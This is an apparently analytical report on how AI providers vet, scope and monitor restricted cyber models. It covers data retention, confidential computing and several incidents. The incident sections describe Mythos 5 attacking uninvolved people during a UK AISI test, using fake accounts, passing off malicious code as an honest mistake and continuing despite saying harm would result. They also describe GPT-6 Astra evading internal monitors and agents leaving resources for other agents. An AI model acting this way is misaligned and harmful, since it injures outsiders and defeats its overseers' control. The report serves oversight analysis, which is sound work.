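### Approved-use scoping

The help pages OpenAI has published since then suggest what approved-use scoping means in practice. Each approval is limited to internal security work by certain users, with certain models, in a named organisation and workspace or API project. These limits determine where requests may come from. A customer could attack a stranger's server without breaking any of them except the general promise to act with permission. The list of approved internet addresses for GPT-6 Cyber has the same limitation, since it covers the machines that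 call the model, not the machines the model attacks.

OpenAI leaves it to customers to list the permitted targets. In August it advised them to specify which systems and actions they had authorised, and to enforce this through permission settings in its coding tool Codex. It also strongly encouraged them to use a mode that reviews an agent's riskier actions before the agent takes them. But customers can change the review policy, so the mode mainly helps those who want to stay within authorised limits.

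GPT-6 Cyber is much better than its predecessor at respecting such bounds. In OpenAI's tests without deployment safety prompts, it avoided exploiting out-of-scope services 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. That reduces the failure rate from about one in 18 to about one in 1,400. With the prompts, OpenAI recorded no failures. This lowers the risk that an honest tester's agent will exploit another company's machine, but it offers little protection against a dishonest tester, who can describe that machine as in scope.

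OpenAI allows customers to test systems they do not own if they have explicit permission. But its onboarding guide does not count "externally offered security services" as internal use, and its main help page directs customers with outward-facing work to a separate partner programme. A firm that tests its clients' networks therefore probably needs the partner programme. Neither page explains what evidence of a client's consent OpenAI would want.

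OpenAI asks for even less information about what happens to the findings. In April it said it wanted participants to "share what they discover", but its current access and onboarding pages do not require customers to report the flaws they find or to tell OpenAI how many they have kept to themselves.

### Misuse monitoring

OpenAI has described its monitoring in general terms since the pilot, when it said that automated classifiers would look for suspicious cyber activity. In August it promised improved monitoring within weeks. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the company had trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, so a flagged user can face restrictions without being suspended.

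With GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI added guardrails that are supposed to flag misuse and keep the model's actions within the user's intent and authorisation. A classifier can often infer intent from a long session. Authorisation is harder to infer, because the system owner's agreement may never appear in the prompts. OpenAI's help pages do not explain how a guardrail would detect such an agreement, what triggers a flag or whether a person reviews it. They also do not mention anyone comparing a customer's activity with the work described in its application.

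OpenAI also runs a separate system that looks for misaligned behaviour, meaning harmful actions that the model takes on its own. It applied this system to all external use of GPT-6 Astra in which the model operates tools. The system might notice an agent straying from its task, but an agent that faithfully carries out a criminal's instructions is not misaligned in this sense. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when researchers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks.

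OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) a month. Even if nine-tenths of that was the same material sent repeatedly, reading the rest would take thousands of people working full time, so monitoring on this scale has to be mostly automatic. Human reviewers can examine only what the classifiers select, so they probably don't see what the classifiers miss.

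OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy blueprint published on 21 October, treats monitoring partly as a lesson from incidents in which agents escaped their limits. It proposes that governments require model developers, hosting services, businesses that deploy AI and users to secure the systems they control. It also urges them to give defenders access to advanced AI. A duty to secure one's own systems would make stolen access less likely, but it would not establish whether a customer had permission to attack someone else's system.

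### Zero data retention

OpenAI warned in April that access to its permissive models might come with limits on "no-visibility uses" such as zero data retention (ZDR), under which it does not keep prompts and responses. It was especially concerned about customers who reach its models through another company's platform, where it may know less about who is using them and why. Neither the warning nor the later terms require customers in the top tier to give up ZDR. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* also reported the limits as a possibility, keeping OpenAI's "may".

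Under the November terms, organisations approved for Daybreak do not automatically get ZDR, but they can request it separately. API projects that use GPT-6 Cyber with ZDR generally need an additional safeguard called Private Safety Processing. The help pages do not include this requirement for GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model that completed 95% of the advanced requests. Customers can also use that model through Amazon Bedrock, one of the outside platforms OpenAI was wary of in April, but they still need OpenAI's approval.

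Individuals have less privacy. OpenAI announced that from 29 November it would use content from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models and its safeguards against cyber misuse, even if the user had turned off the general training setting. A lone researcher in the lower tier may therefore leave a fuller record than a large organisation using a far more permissive model. Anthropic's exemptions create a similar imbalance.

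### Enforcement

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many trusted-access customers it has investigated, suspended or removed for misuse. Its help pages explain how individuals can lose access for other reasons, such as removing their security key or switching to an ineligible plan. They also mention notices about "a different eligibility or policy decision", which could include misuse, but give no examples or totals.

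The one large withdrawal of access that OpenAI has acknowledged followed a fault in its own identity checks. The company removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts and invited their owners to apply again. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one person describes losing access after more than a month, verifying again as instructed and then failing the new check. OpenAI's support staff cannot override such a result or explain the checks behind it. The company has not said whether the fault allowed people to pass who should have failed, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone unsuitable had access under the looser safeguards.

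## Monitoring use when the customer keeps the logs

A provider that deletes every prompt once it has answered can only judge requests one at a time, and a lot of cyber misuse looks harmless when judged that way. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A student might ask any of these questions, but together they could be preparation for a break-in.

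It is also hard to detect a stolen API key from a single request, and harder still to detect misuse when agents divide a job among themselves. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A classifier given one request from one of those agents would have no information about the rest of the operation.

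Cross-session monitoring looks for patterns across many requests or accounts, so it needs some record of earlier ones. By 2 April 2026, five days before launching Project Glasswing, Anthropic had finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. On 9 June it began keeping prompts and outputs for 30 days on all its Mythos-class models, which include the publicly available Claude Fable versions. The rule applied on every platform and mainly affected organisations that previously had zero data retention (ZDR).

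Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, none of the company's staff can read this material by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

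Anthropic has not explained why it chose 30 days. The period is long enough to cover most of the month-long campaign that one hacker ran with stolen keys, but it is short for investigating a leak. If a customer's employee sells a newly found flaw in March and attackers first use it in June, the transcript will have been deleted, unless something about it looked suspicious at the time.

### Why banks objected

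In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would create "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. Many customers in regulated industries accepted the security argument but still found the models difficult to use under it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a company adding another "trusted data vendor" has to notify its own customers and update its contracts. Many firms also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Their own staff have the training and clearance to review such material, which Anthropic's reviewers lack.

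European law is a further obstacle. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that letting a provider retain data is awkward to approve under the EU's data protection regulation and the separate rules for health and financial records.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* concludes that customers objected only to who carried out the review. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, which includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, worked with Anthropic on an alternative. They defined who would hold the data and the keys, what automated review could access, and when a person could look at the data.

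Customers using restricted models have another good reason to object to the provider keeping logs. A bank that uses such a model to search its own systems sends the provider a list of flaws it has not yet fixed. Thirty days of these lists from many banks would be very valuable to a thief. Leaving each list with its bank reduces that risk, but the provider then loses evidence it could have used to check the bank's claim that it uses the model only for defence.

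### Two systems that leave the data with the customer

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August, and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September. In both systems, software scans stored prompts and responses for patterns, and the provider's staff do not see them. The table compares the two with Anthropic's ordinary 30-day retention.

| | Anthropic's ordinary retention | Private Safety Processing with ZDR | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
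|---|---|---|---|
| Location of prompts and responses | Anthropic's or the cloud platform's storage | Customer's own cloud storage | Customer's own cloud storage |
| Encryption keys | Eligible customers can add their own | Customer can hold a key that OpenAI needs | Customer can hold them |
| Who or what reads the content | Automated systems, then approved reviewers | OpenAI's automated systems | Automated systems run by Anthropic, Amazon or Google |
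| What the provider's staff learn from a flag | The flagged content | Category and severity | What the customer reports back |
| Who investigates | Anthropic | Customer, with the full alert | Customer, with a "Safety Case" |
| Who can act on the flag | Anthropic | OpenAI and the customer | Customer first |

Suppose Houze's two conversations take place at a bank that uses OpenAI's system. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, the consultancy Convective's reading of OpenAI's technical guide, describes what happens to each exchange. The system encrypts the exchange and writes it to the bank's own Amazon or Microsoft storage if a safety classifier refers it for further analysis or a sampling policy selects it. The record expires after 30 days, and the bank must not set its storage to delete it earlier. OpenAI keeps an index entry that points to the record but no copy of it.

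When the second conversation arrives, OpenAI's software can read it together with the stored record of the first. If the combination looks dangerous, the bank receives a full alert, and OpenAI receives only the type of activity and its severity. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company can use this signal to decide whether to act against the account. The bank can investigate in its own systems and can share the conversations with OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

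The first step is the weak point because a question about a software vulnerability may look so ordinary that no classifier flags it. If the sampling policy does not select it either, the system has no record to compare with the second conversation.

OpenAI's software can read data that its staff cannot. OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ* explains how customer-held keys work in the company's ordinary enterprise products. OpenAI creates a key for each piece of data, then encrypts that key with a master key that stays in the customer's key-management service. OpenAI never sees the master key, but it has permission to ask the service to decrypt the data keys, so its software can read the content for as long as the customer allows it. Convective reports that in Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt a record if the customer has turned on its own keys.

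At a bank that uses Anthropic's system, the prompts and responses go to the bank's cloud storage, and neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. Automated systems then analyse a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. Anthropic has not disclosed how long the window is.

When these systems find a pattern, they create a Safety Case, an alert that contains no prompts or responses. The bank's security team collects it from the bank's storage or through an API, then reads the conversations itself. The team also reports back to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026). On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, Amazon and Google operate the safeguards and all the data stays within their environments, so Anthropic has even less access to the evidence.

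OpenAI began phasing in its system on 22 September, according to Convective. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper for that month, and its developer documentation now cites one. Anthropic opened a public beta to eligible organisations on 23 November, with support for Microsoft's platform still to come.

Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention (ZDR) on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the system meant to replace its 30-day record was ready. For almost twelve weeks, some of its largest customers could use these models with neither the record nor its replacement in place. The exemptions also cover internal work in the Cyber Verification Program.

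### Who learns about a flag

Anthropic's design sends each flag to the people who can most easily tell whether it is real. If an employee at the bank has been probing a competitor's network, the bank's security team can find out that nobody assigned the work. If a thief is using one of the bank's keys, the team can see that the requests don't come from the bank's own programs and cancel the key. It can also check whether an agent has strayed from the systems it was supposed to test. A reviewer at Anthropic would have to ask the bank for this information.

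This arrangement fails if the institution itself is misusing the model. The testing firm in the earlier example passes vetting and later agrees to supply exploits to a foreign government. The Safety Case goes to the firm's own security team, which may know about the contract or answer to someone who does. The team can close the case as authorised work. Any report it then sends to Anthropic is another self-attestation by the firm.

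Anthropic may have some information about use that does not come from the customer. Under its zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreements, it keeps the results of its safety classifiers so that it can enforce its usage policy. When it announced the new safeguards, it did not say whether this would continue. If it does, Anthropic could notice that a customer's requests keep triggering the classifiers, but this would be unsurprising for a red team whose job is to write exploits.

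OpenAI's design works better here because the provider gets a signal whatever the customer's security team decides. OpenAI could suspend the testing firm even if the firm insisted that nothing was wrong. But it could not learn from the signal whether the work was authorised. An alert for high-severity exploit development, for example, could come from a legitimate test for a client or from an illegal sale to a government. OpenAI would have to ask the firm, which would choose what to show. A refusal to share anything might look suspicious, but an honest firm might also refuse in order to protect its clients' secrets.

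CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) reports how the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia described Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions in August. He said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. Eight days later, Anthropic announced a system in which the customer holds both the case and the alert.

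OpenAI can also use a stronger measure, which it calls Safety Retention. It can make particular models ineligible for zero data retention (ZDR) for a particular customer if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severely risky activity. It can then keep the content that its classifiers flag and have people read it, which would show OpenAI far more than a category and a severity.

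But OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing first. A dishonest customer would then know to expect scrutiny, and the new rule would not give OpenAI the customer's earlier conversations. Safety Retention is probably more useful for stopping misuse than for proving that it happened.

A milder version of the same power, called Private Retention, lets OpenAI store a customer's content, encrypted, on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Nobody reviews the content unless the law requires a review. Private Retention does little to establish whether a test was authorised, but it stops the customer from deleting the record.

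### Why most flags are probably false

Even a good monitoring system will mostly flag honest people if misuse is rare. To take made-up numbers, suppose 5,000 approved people use a restricted model and five of them misuse it. If the system catches 90% of the misusers and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else, it will flag about 100 honest people and four or five misusers.

- Real flags: 90% of 5 is 4.5.
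- False flags: 2% of 4,995 is about 100.
- Share of flags that are real: 4.5 out of about 104, or roughly 4%.

A provider that suspended everyone the system flagged would lock out about 100 defenders to stop four or five people. Even if the system caught all five, only about 5% of its flags would be correct. Cutting false alarms would help much more. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% instead of 2%, the system would flag about five honest users, and nearly half of its flags would be correct.

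A rate that low is hard to achieve when people send many requests. If a classifier wrongly flags only one request in 10,000 and its errors are independent, an honest user who sends 1,000 requests a month has almost a 10% chance of at least one false flag each month. An agent can send 1,000 requests much faster than a person. Monitoring across sessions could help by treating one odd request as weak evidence and waiting for others that fit the same pattern.

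Security work makes false flags more likely because honest testers use the same techniques as attackers. A request to write an exploit would deserve attention if it came from an accountant, but red teams make such requests every day. The refusal rates Campbell and colleagues found for student defenders came from older models judging single prompts. Those rates do not carry over to today's monitoring, but they suggest that 2% may be optimistic for security teams.

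Human review helps a great deal. Suppose a reviewer with access to the conversations and the test authorisations checks all 104 flags, clears 95% of the false ones and confirms 90% of the real ones. About nine flags would remain, of which four would be real. Anthropic likewise says that human reviewers add value by confirming misuse and clearing false positives. OpenAI's staff cannot do this from a category and a severity alone. The customer has the conversations and usually the authorisations, so its reviewers are best able to recognise honest testing, but they also have the most reason to clear a dishonest colleague.

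A provider could get some evidence of misuse without seeing any content by counting flags for each organisation. Suppose the 5,000 users belonged to 200 organisations with 25 users each, and the 2% rate is monthly. An honest organisation would then have an average of one user flagged every two months, while an organisation where all 25 users were taking part in misuse would have 22 or 23 flagged in a single month. The provider would have to compare each organisation with similar customers, since an honest penetration-testing firm might trigger far more flags than a hospital. Under its design, OpenAI has the data for such counts.

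Neither company published a detection rate or a false-alarm rate when it announced its system, so outsiders cannot replace the invented numbers above with real ones. Anthropic's CyScenarioBench results show how well its classifiers can stop a known kind of attack within a session, but not how often the company finds misuse spread over weeks or flags honest work.

Providers could measure detection by having trusted testers imitate misuse across several accounts and recording how many of these attempts the system finds. False alarms are harder for Anthropic to measure under its new design, because only the customer knows how an investigation ended. Anthropic could calculate the false alarm rate if customers' reports included the outcome of every case. But an institution hiding its own misuse would report a false alarm, which would make the system look less accurate than it was.

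### Checking the monitoring software and the logs

A customer that lets a provider's software read its prompts has to trust that the software does only what the provider describes. The provider's concern is that a customer who controls the storage could remove or change records. Gogia argues that the difficult part of such systems is verification, not technical feasibility. Confidential computing could reduce both parties' concerns.

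Confidential computing processes data inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine. Not even the machine's operator should be able to read the data there. The hardware can also prove to an outsider which program is running inside, a process called attestation. For a monitoring system, it could work as follows:

1. When the monitoring program loads, the processor computes a cryptographic hash of its code.
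2. The processor signs the hash with a secret key built into the chip.
3. The customer's key-management service checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a version the customer has approved.
4. If they match, the service releases the key that decrypts the logs.

If somebody at the provider replaced the program with one that copied prompts to an employee's screen, the hash would change and the logs would stay encrypted. This lets the customer test the company's promise about its staff. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* describes this use of attestation as a way to limit what a system can use data for.

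Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is harmless or accurate. Somebody still has to read the code, and a provider would be reluctant to show its classifiers to all its customers, since a dishonest customer could study them. An independent auditor could examine the code in confidence and publish only the hash of the version it approved.

The hardware checks can also have flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a weakness, which Meta fixed, that could have exposed users' messages while the attestation report still appeared valid.

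Anthropic and OpenAI have both worked on these techniques. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* includes isolated hardware and attestation among the guarantees a service provider should offer. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that these techniques can support strong safeguards without routine human access to data, but he lists software updates and appeals among the remaining challenges. Providers need to update classifiers often, and every update changes the program's hash, so customers would have to approve each new version. Appeals are awkward because the person deciding one needs to see evidence that the system is designed to hide. Neither company mentioned attestation when it announced its monitoring system.

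The provider could detect missing records fairly simply, because every request passes through its servers before reaching the customer's storage. It could hash each record together with the previous record's hash, and would need to keep only the latest hash and a count of the records, with none of their content. The monitoring program could later repeat the calculation on the stored logs. If the customer had deleted or altered any record, the results would not match.

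If the customer ran the monitoring program in its own cloud account, attestation would also let the provider confirm that the customer had not modified the program to falsely report that the logs were complete. If the program reported a gap, the provider could suspend access until the customer explained it, but could not recover the missing record.

OpenAI's index already allows a simpler check for deletions, because deleting a record would leave an index entry that points to a missing record. But the index covers only the exchanges that OpenAI's system selected and stored, so it cannot show that the log contains everything the customer did with the model.

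A complete log would be most useful when an agent carried out the work, because the agent's commands pass through the model and the log would show which machines it attacked. If a person instead copied an exploit from the model and ran it by hand, the log would contain the exploit but not the address of the machine the person attacked.

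## Two incidents in which use went beyond what was approved

In April 2026, people whom Anthropic had never approved reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview for two weeks. In July, an approved institution ran a legitimate test of Mythos Preview's successor, Claude Mythos 5, and the model attacked people who had nothing to do with the test.

### Access through a vendor, April 2026

Bloomberg reported the first incident on 21 April. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* relays Bloomberg's finding that a small group had gained access to Mythos on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. The group collects information about unreleased AI models in a private Discord channel. An employee of an Anthropic contractor appears to have helped them get in.

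Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", meaning systems that another company runs for its work with Anthropic. It did not name the vendor, and it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that vendor or affected Anthropic's core systems.

The incident became known because the group talked to journalists, giving Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. They still had access when the story appeared, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. Nothing in Anthropic's statement suggests that the company had noticed the group on its own.

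The group said it was curious, and Bloomberg reported that it had used the model continuously but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic later said it had found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos-class models up to August 2026, which is consistent with Bloomberg's report. Neither account covers what the group learned or kept. Anthropic may not have a full record of those two weeks, because its 30-day retention rule for these models began only in June.

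Anthropic does not appear to have published the results of its investigation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security drive that began in early April and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. It does not mention the vendor incident.

David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also thought China had probably already got in, but that is a guess. His argument that wide access makes a leak likely is stronger. If, hypothetically, 5,000 people had access and each had a one in 5,000 chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 63%.

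Vetting had answered at most part of the first of the three questions. Anthropic presumably knew the vendor, and the contractor knew its employee, but nobody had approved the rest of the group. They never applied, so nobody had asked them which systems they would use the model on or what they would do with any flaws they found. The incident did not require any Glasswing partner to break its promise to use the model for defence.

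### A government test that reached strangers, July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. As a trusted partner of the AI companies, it can switch off their cyber classifiers to find out the most a model can do. In July it ran seven models as agents on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data, an exercise called capture the flag. AISI gave the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools.

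UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs. AISI counted 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations outside the test, across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when another developer warned that the code was malicious, the model called the problem an honest mistake, pretended to correct it and tried to add the code again. The maintainer never accepted the change. The run ended when the model reached the limit on how much text it could process.

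In other runs, agents set up a fake payment page that distributed malware and tried to log in to a real developer's account on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. One agent also left public messages on GitHub inviting other agents to reuse its accounts and materials, and later agents did so. An agent with an internet connection can publish what it produces even if the institution using it intends to keep everything private.

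On the morning of 28 July, the AISI security team's general monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. The evaluation team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour. The unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, so they went unnoticed for up to three days. During that time, the agent was trying to deceive the people best placed to stop it.

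AISI found no resulting harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. It acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, but someone less careful might have run it on an ordinary computer.

Mistakes in the test contributed. Some prompts wrongly put off limits a part of the network that the intended solution required. XenoSpectrum reports that in seven of ten Mythos 5 runs with this error, the model tried to attack the forbidden part. In some other runs, agents attacked outsiders even though their instructions were correct. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

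On 30 July, before AISI published its report, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that this happened during tests with the company Irregular, after a misunderstanding left the test environment connected to the internet. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. The company had held the evidence for months, which shows that keeping logs does little to expose incidents unless someone searches them properly.

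### What AISI and Anthropic changed

AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users they had contacted. It also began to build finer network controls and real-time monitoring, and to check that each task can be solved as intended. By early August it had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

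Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and then resumed them under new practices. By default, testers must run the model in an isolated environment with no internet access, and check the isolation before each evaluation. Every prompt must specify the allowed targets and actions. A monitor given the same limits watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the exercise if the model exceeds those limits.

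These practices are for testers. Partners that use Mythos 5 in their own security work also need guidance, and in August Anthropic was still developing companion practices for them. AISI stressed that the configurations it tested were not commercially available, which is reassuring for the general public but less so for Glasswing. iTnews points out that Glasswing customers received Mythos 5 without the safety classifiers built into its public counterpart, Fable 5. A penetration tester who gives an agent a hard task and an open connection is working in conditions fairly close to AISI's.

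### Whether the model knew its targets were real

During the worst run, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, clearer information about the targets should prevent it from happening again. AISI's researchers tested that explanation by replaying the incident with simulated tools, so the model could not reach anyone.

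Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, describe the method. A long-running agent periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then did two things with each edited summary:

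- They let the model continue its task and recorded whether it attacked.
- They asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test.

After about four edits, the model answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it kept attacking in every sample, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The instruction appeared in a summary, and it might work better in the prompt, where a customer would normally put it.

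The model's reasons were often poor. The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human developer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model reached whatever conclusion allowed it to carry on. The evidence supports that description, though it cannot establish what the model actually "believed". Five other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

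Newer Claude models attacked less often. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. If that is why, the improvement may not carry over to a customer's real work. Not every newer model improved. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra made such attacks more often than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's much better figures for staying in scope come from its own tests of a different model, GPT-6 Cyber.

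AISI's identity, purpose and good faith were never in doubt. On 24 July it could have honestly signed a statement that it would attack only its own ranges, and the statement would have been false by the next day. Vetting an institution establishes what its people intend, but its AI agents may act differently.

### Which controls would have helped

Anthropic and OpenAI now require several of the following controls from customers, at least in their higher tiers. The table gives a judgement of how each control would have worked in the two incidents.

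| Control | Vendor access, April | AISI test, July |
|---|---|---|
| User limits | Probably no help, if the group shared access that already existed | No help: the approved team was running the test |
| Short-lived credentials | Little help while an insider could obtain new ones | No help: nobody had stolen access to the model |
| Network restrictions | Might have prevented it, depending on where the group connected from | Would have prevented it, if they kept the agent inside the range |
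| Live review | Could have revealed unexpected users, but probably not harmful requests | Could have stopped it early, if the reviewer knew the permitted targets |

User limits and short-lived credentials work best against outsiders and people who steal credentials. The April group seems to have had help from someone with a legitimate job, who might have counted as one permitted user and received each new credential. Short-lived credentials would at least have ended the group's access soon after the vendor removed that person.

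An approved list of internet addresses, like the one OpenAI uses for GPT-6 Cyber, would have stopped members who connected from home, but not requests from the vendor's own machines. A more direct remedy is to limit which models each vendor account can use. Underhill (2026), in *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, recommends giving third parties only the access a task requires, and only while they need it. If the vendor's work did not involve Mythos Preview, its accounts should not have been able to reach the model.

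Classifiers that look for attacks would probably have missed the April group if, as reported, it didn't attack anything. Someone checking which accounts had used the model might have noticed the group on the first day. This check requires only account records, so it would work even for a customer with zero data retention.

In July the important restriction was on where the agent could connect, not where requests to the model came from. Cutting off the internet would have fully protected the maintainer. A list of approved sites might not have, because many security tools are published on GitHub and AISI wanted its agents to be able to download them. AISI would have had to let the agent read from GitHub but not post there. Penetration testers have a harder problem because their agents often have to reach a client's systems over the internet, but they can still limit connections to the addresses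 the client has authorised.

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, mainly blamed the summer's incidents on a lack of live review. "You just don't test without monitoring," he told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*). He is right about July, because AISI's team recognised the attack within minutes of looking.

What a monitor catches also depends on its design. Anthropic tested several kinds on the incidents it had disclosed on 30 July. In one, Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly stating that its surroundings were simulated. A monitor that read the model's reasoning after the event would have missed this, because the reasoning led the monitor to the same wrong conclusion. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught such behaviour.

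Fable 5's classifiers would also have blocked the three main incidents, but most such blocks are removed for customers in the higher access tiers. For these customers, a monitor has to compare each action with a list of permitted targets and give little weight to the model's explanation. AISI could easily have supplied that list because it owned the ranges, but a provider monitoring a penetration-testing firm would have to get the list from the firm.

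## The NSA and Claude Mythos: an institution that both defends and attacks

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which has used Claude Mythos since at least April 2026, breaks into foreign networks and also protects the US government's classified systems. CPO Magazine describes the NSA's operations as ranging from legal interception to offensive attacks. The NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, also leads US Cyber Command, which defends military networks and attacks those of adversaries. Unlike a penetration-testing firm, an intelligence agency that breaks into foreign networks cannot give its AI provider a list of permitted targets, because its list is secret and the owners of those networks never gave permission.

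The NSA would pass almost any vetting, because its identity and skill are well established and its security rules are probably stricter than any that Anthropic requires of a bank. But vetting could not show whether a given employee was using the model to protect a network or to break into one, since the agency employs people to do both.

### What reporters have found

Nearly everything the public knows about the NSA's use of Mythos comes from unnamed sources. In April, Axios' *Scoop* cited two people who said the agency was using Mythos Preview. One of them said the NSA was among the organisations whose access Anthropic had not announced. Axios could not establish what the NSA was doing with the model, but noted that other organisations mostly used it to search their own systems for flaws. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond.

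In May, Politico reported that Rudd had set up a task force across the NSA and Cyber Command. According to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, Politico had three sources, and the task force was to work out how to run commercial AI models safely on the most highly classified networks. Charles Moore, a former deputy commander of Cyber Command, said AI was becoming essential to both offensive and defensive operations, but a former official's comment is weaker evidence than a description of the task force's orders would be. In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, the command's chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, discussed both kinds of operation on the record, but not the use of Mythos.

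In June, the Financial Times cited "people familiar with the arrangement" in reporting that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations and that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to help. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* adds that the sources did not know whether the engineers were assisting live operations, but expected the model to be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran.

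Other summaries of the story are more cautious. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, writes that the agency first used Mythos on its own systems, then tested Microsoft's, and then began to explore offensive use. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026) calls the use of Mythos in offensive missions unconfirmed.

The best evidence so far is a New York Times article from August, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Officials told the Times that the NSA had versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis and was using them to test the US military's defences and to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Current and former officials also described tests of how well Mythos could hack into highly protected foreign networks.

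The NSA has therefore very likely at least prepared to use Mythos for attacks. It is still unknown whether the agency has broken into a foreign network with the model's help.

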